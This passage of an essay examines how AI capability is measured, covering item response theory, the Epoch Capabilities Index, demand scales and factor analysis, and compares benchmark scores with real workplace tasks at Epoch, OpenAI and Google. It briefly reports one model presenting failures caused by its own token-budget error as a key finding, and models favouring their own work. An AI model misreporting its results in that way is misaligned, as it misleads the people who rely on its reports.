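| 2 | 88% | 50% |

Suppose one model solves 73% of items like the easy one, and another solves 50% of items like the hard one. The second model has the lower score but the higher ability, 2 compared with 1. The two models can be compared even if they answered none of the same questions, as long as enough other models have answered both kinds to establish how much harder the hard ones are.

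A version for multiple-choice questions adds a third parameter, a minimum success rate that accounts for guessing. In either version, θ is only whatever makes success on these items more likely. Researchers still need an argument of the kind the three theories describe to call it "reasoning".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses the same formula but treats each benchmark as a single item and replaces the chance of success with the model's score. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at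 150, and covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing.

The index predicts some results that didn't go into it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a separate index from different benchmarks, which had a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's across 118 model versions. So the overall ranking of models doesn't depend much on which large collection of benchmarks one uses.

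But a single number omits some real differences. Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that needed two dimensions to explain most of the variation, general capability and "Claudiness" (being good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics).

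The number also depends on how researchers divide the tests. If they split a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, that benchmark gets twice the weight, even though the models answered the same questions.

### Scales for what a task demands

In item response theory, adding new models can change the estimates for old ones. To avoid this, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for this, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above.

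In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the paper's authors.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

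The ratings also show what existing benchmarks require. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it for many reasons besides poor logic.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. For comparison, they trained a small language model to make the same prediction from the question's text. The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen correctly answered question higher than a randomly chosen incorrectly answered one. Guessing would give 0.50.

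| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings therefore help most on unfamiliar material, where predictions are most useful. They worked less well for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and few of the questions resemble an agent's work, so the study provides little evidence about tool use or long tasks.

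One of the 18 scales, called volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. METR uses human time as its main measure of difficulty, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complication that can make an easy task look hard. For example, ten simple sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but doing them doesn't require better arithmetic.

### Do the abilities separate?

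If reasoning, tool use and long-horizon action are different abilities, some models should be good at one and poor at another. Researchers usually check for this pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, that would explain the correlations between scores on many tests.

Kearns applied it to 4,395 open models and 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Other researchers had found a similar factor and interpreted it as general ability. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected the number of parameters in each model.

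Kearns's structured capabilities model therefore lets abilities depend on model size, and relates abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With these changes, the dominant factor split into three main ones, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. He associates them roughly with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning steps and an intuition for meaning, and with keeping track of changes over several steps.

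He concludes that the general factor was a proxy for model size. However, when he kept the S-shaped curve and left out size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The factor seems to have broken up because of the curve, not because of the information about size. The average correlation between tasks also fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed what size could predict. Something besides parameter count makes models good at many tasks, and the amount and quality of training are obvious candidates.

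Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict how the top fifth of models would do on a task he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't account for measurement error and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

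None of his tasks involved tools or long work, so we need other evidence on those. Epoch AI's index closely fits METR's time horizons, which suggests that general ability and long-horizon action move together. But the problem with the shoe sizes applies here too. The models span several years, and newer ones tend to have had more training of every kind, so two separate abilities would still rise together. Tests of long work also usually require both reasoning and tools, so their scores overlap regardless of how the abilities are related.

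Comparing models of similar overall strength reduces this problem. Among the five leading models compared earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was second on GPQA Diamond and last on Terminal-Bench, so a model's skill at science questions does not fully predict its skill at computer work.

Seeing what happens when developers change one part of training is even more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to reason at length, including fairly small ones. This is good evidence that knowledge and reasoning are at least partly separate. Researchers could test the three abilities in the same way by training separate copies of one model on mathematics, tool use and long tasks, then measuring all three abilities in every copy.

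### Is an equal gain in score an equal gain in ability?

People also use these numbers to estimate how fast AI is improving, which requires an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that we have no such scale for AI capability.

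A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. Lewis points out that a ranking can still be right when the test is only loosely connected to the ability, but a claim about how much better one pupil is needs an almost exact connection.

Item response theory converts scores into units of ability, but the size of those units depends on the curve that researchers assume. On the usual curve, with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a test is a gain of one unit, and so is going from 73% to 88%. The first gain cuts errors by less than a third and the second by more than half, which matters much more for an agent that has to get many steps right in a row. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. If the right curve also varies from one benchmark to another, the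 scores establish only the order of the models.

This matters when judging whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and METR's time horizons. The best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Their scores then improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. Lewis offers another explanation, which is that the tests may have changed along with the models. Many of the benchmarks introduced around that time tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were especially good at.

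The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. The result fits Lewis's explanation, but Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and that developers haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions. Ho and colleagues also tested their own method of detecting acceleration on simulated data with steady progress, and it wrongly found acceleration 38% of the time. The acceleration in these scores may well be real, but it is weak evidence that general ability has accelerated.

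The choice of scale can change the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons rank models similarly, but the index has risen roughly linearly while the horizons have grown exponentially. If hours were the true scale of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds this implausible, and it does seem wrong as a claim about ability, though it accurately describes the hours.

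One reply is to base the scale on something outside the models and benchmarks, such as how many people can answer a question, so that new models or benchmarks wouldn't stretch it. Zhou and colleagues say their scales support claims like "twice as demanding", because they have a true zero and each level has a meaning outside AI. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question at one level as at the level below. But equal steps in rarity needn't be equal steps in ability. The fastest of 100 runners may beat the fastest of 10 by several seconds, while the fastest of 10,000 beats the fastest of 1,000 by much less. Zhou and colleagues also set the levels largely by judgement, without testing thousands of people on each question.

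Most decisions don't require a scale of general ability. They can rely on the chance that an agent finishes a certain kind of task, the hours of human work this replaces and the cost of an attempt. These all have real units, so it is clear what doubling any of them means. If an agent's success rate on day-long software repairs rises from 40% to 60%, a company can work out what that is worth without deciding whether the agent has become 50% more capable.

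## Whether test results predict real work

An agent that completes 60% of the day-long repairs in a test may do much worse on a company's own repairs, because test tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways.

A test task usually gives the agent a clear request and all the files it needs. An employee might instead get a message that "some invoices look wrong" and have to find out which ones, ask a colleague why the software rounds amounts as it does, and learn that the largest customer has a special discount. Employees build up this kind of context over months. Feedback also tends to be slower at work, where the company may not discover until the end of the quarter that the invoices are still wrong. And a program can grade most test tasks, but a person has to read a business plan to judge whether it is good.

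Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as schools prepare pupils for an exam.

Some of the differences make tests harder than real work. An employee can ask what a request means or hand in a draft and revise it, while an agent in a test often gets one attempt and no feedback.

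Benchmarks also cover some jobs far better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of 923 occupations and found that only 208 included a task with at least five test questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It also counted only public benchmarks that models have not saturated. Still, the uneven coverage is what one would expect if researchers mostly test work that a program can grade.

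### Why easily graded work improves first

Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works best when a program can score millions of attempts, as in programming and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, the method is poorly suited to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

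The tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on, so AI may improve faster on benchmarks than in a typical job. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own evidence that AI progress has accelerated, because the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics.

Suppose a job requires deciding what to build and then building it. An agent decides well 40% of the time and builds well 50% of the time. If the two are independent, it does the whole job well 20% of the time. Training then raises its success at building to 95%. A programming benchmark would show a gain of 45 points, but success at the whole job would rise only 18 points, to 38%.

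### Work samples graded by experts

One way to avoid this bias is to have people grade the work. In OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, models produce professional work such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. It covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

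When OpenAI released GDPval, graders rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. These scores measure how models compare with experts, not how often they complete a task successfully. If graders never declared a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 50%. A model can also win with work a client would send back, if the expert's version is worse.

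GDPval still removes much of what makes work difficult, because the model gets complete instructions and delivers its work once. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses it as an example of "searching under the streetlight", which means looking where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The paper praises the care that went into GDPval but calls predicting automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". That criticism seems too strong for a test that people grade, since a model that couldn't write a decent brief when given all the facts would probably not manage it with fewer.

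In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to the choice of occupations. They think anyone tracking the best models should test them in the fields where AI will matter most, rather than weight fields by their share of GDP. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a reasonable way to compare expensive models, but scores in those fields are weak evidence of how much of the whole economy AI could take over.

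The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete freelance projects. According to the United Nations University, each project comes with the client's original brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered for pay. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's version.

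Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. A commenter on the post by Hong and colleagues says there were 240 projects, so 2.5% would be six. The same commenter writes that 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The successes included sound effects for retro games, logos and interactive charts. This result is from October 2025, before the release of GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

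The two benchmarks gave very different impressions of AI in late 2025, but their results are compatible. Many GDPval tasks are mainly writing and analysis, which suit language models, while the freelance projects tend to be longer and often require video, audio or design files. A nearly finished freelance project also counts as a failure, while a model that loses a close comparison on GDPval may still have done usable work.

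### An organisation's own tasks

Another approach is to test AI on the work of one organisation, whose staff know what good work looks like. Epoch AI tests models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

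Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, which is the share of requirements their work met, not the share of tasks they completed. Hong and colleagues explain that every piece of work would have been rejected or revised if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that could meet most of the requirements for layout, code and calculation and still leave a reader who trusted it worse off than with no report.

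In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

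The 17-point difference suggests that a general index can miss what matters to a particular employer. But October's set had only 11 tasks, so large differences on three or four of them could produce most of such a gap, and another organisation might find the opposite ranking.

The same work can look nearly good enough or completely inadequate, depending on the scoring rule. Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average but completed no task to the required standard. Neither figure measures how much time the work would save, which depends on how long an employee needs to find and fix the mistakes. A human baseline would also help, because even a good new employee might not reach 100% on a first draft. People's work often needs revision, as human-written patches did when software maintainers reviewed them.

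The choice of tasks also biases the test. Epoch AI dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. Dropping it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but a model's score will understate its usefulness if researchers keep removing the tasks it has mastered.

### Records of use

A company can examine the tasks its staff already give to agents instead of designing new ones. This avoids artificial tasks, but nobody controls which tasks the agents get.

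OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well agents complete tasks delegated by the company's own researchers. In November, agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in an article for TechRadar, adds that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A company that relied on the 46% figure alone might delegate tasks that agents usually fail.

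An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company classified tasks in September. An AI agent examined each session and judged whether it had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, without timing anyone, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result considerably. Suppose agents get 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. If the unclear tasks are left out, the reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. People could narrow this range by examining a random sample of the unclear cases.

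Changes in what researchers delegate are a bigger problem for the trend. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of checks on training runs and 20% of difficult coding tasks. If a tenth of the delegated tasks are checks and the rest are difficult coding tasks, the overall success rate is 26%. If researchers notice that agents are good at checks and delegate more of them, raising their share to four tenths, the overall rate rises to 44% without any improvement in the agents.

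The overall rate can also fall when agents get better at both kinds of task. Suppose they improve to 90% on checks and 30% on coding, and researchers respond by delegating mostly difficult code, so that only a tenth of the tasks are checks. The overall rate then falls from 44% to 36%.

OpenAI's September report gives some reason to expect both effects, since agents were monitoring runs more than in January and researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours keeps their estimated length roughly constant, but the kind of work can still change. OpenAI could calculate a separate success rate for each kind of work and combine the rates with the same weights every month. Without such a correction, the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that researchers are getting more from agents, but weaker evidence that the agents' ability has doubled.

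The success rate also depends on how much human help is allowed. Over the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unassisted successes would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. Some of those interventions probably corrected mistakes, while others may have supplied information the researcher had left out of the request.

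### Judgment

Judgment includes deciding which problem is worth working on and whether an argument is any good. It is hard to test because there is often no answer key, and experts may disagree. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tests of judgment relevant to AI research.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 partly on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

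These results would be more informative if METR's staff also rated designs by human researchers, without knowing who wrote each design. If they found half the human designs useful and none of the models' designs, the models would clearly lack a skill that the researchers have. If they rejected nearly all the human designs too, the models' score of zero would mainly show that good tests are hard to invent. With philosophical arguments, a model may also lose points for disagreeing with the raters when the raters are wrong.

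In Epoch AI's workplace test, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged its own results, mistaking the effects of a small token budget for a discovery. A model can therefore propose good research ideas and still be bad at carrying out a whole project.

### Do companies' records contradict the benchmarks?

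Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. They rely, he writes, on tasks that a program can grade, which favours clear-cut work. OpenAI and Google have now published data on how agents perform on their staff's real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths predicted from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

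He also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, by comparing the companies' data with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading model at the start of September. These ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because they match the models on both sides of the comparison.

Naam derived his benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, rather than using METR's own measurements. He discusses the objection that the index may not be the right measure, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is about a working week, and METR has found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The model's 80% horizon would then be roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times as long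 as 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Even if it is, OpenAI's and Google's models still do much worse on their own staff's tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Anthropic's lead could matter for forecasts of the best AI anywhere, but Anthropic has published much less data. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute.

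The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR tries to ensure that every task in its tests has a solution. At work, people ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that doesn't exist, or lose interest before a task is finished. If a fifth of work tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can complete only 80% of all the tasks it is given.

The table shows the effect on an agent that would complete half of the ten-hour tasks that are possible, assuming a constant chance of failure per hour of human working time. The 80% length is the task length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of all tasks, including the impossible ones.

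| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% length | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 1.7 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 19% | 11 minutes | 7 hours |
| 25% | never reached | 5.8 hours |

So a moderate number of impossible tasks could produce much of Naam's gap at 80% success, but would have far less effect at 50%. OpenAI's November figure of 46% allows a rough check. If the agents had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, they should complete around 90% of possible three-hour tasks. About half the tasks would have to be impossible to bring the overall rate down to 46%. That seems too many, so there is probably a real gap at 50% too.

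Different definitions of success could explain some of what remains. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that the agent completed without help. METR's agents don't get help either, but their instructions are supposed to include everything they need. A researcher may give an agent a vague request and expect to guide the agent along the way. If the agent then needs one clarification, it hasn't completed the task without help, but this is weak evidence that it couldn't have done so with a complete request.

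The estimates of human time may differ too. METR times people who are new to a task, while an estimate of how long an OpenAI researcher would take may assume someone who already knows the software. If knowing the software makes people three times as fast, a task that METR counts as three hours would count as one hour for OpenAI. Correcting for this alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to 11-fold.

The measured task length also depends on how often researchers ask for each kind of task, because OpenAI's agents do far better at checking training runs than at difficult coding for inference. A benchmark of software tasks is not a sample of this work. Naam is therefore right that a time horizon should not be read as the length of job one can hand over without checking on it. But the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and "wrong" better describes how some people use the charts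 than the charts themselves.

The rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours gives some support to Naam's claim about slower growth. Depending on the assumed curve, it means the 50% length grew two- or threefold in seven or eight months. At the rate of METR's horizons, which have doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown about four- or fivefold. However, a change in what researchers delegate could produce a difference this large in either direction.

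OpenAI or Google could test these explanations on a random sample of delegated tasks. Staff would remove impossible tasks, add any missing information to the requests, and time people new to the work as they did the tasks. The company would then run its agents on the same tasks without help. If the agents still fell far short of their benchmark horizons, unclear requests and different ways of counting could no longer explain the gap.
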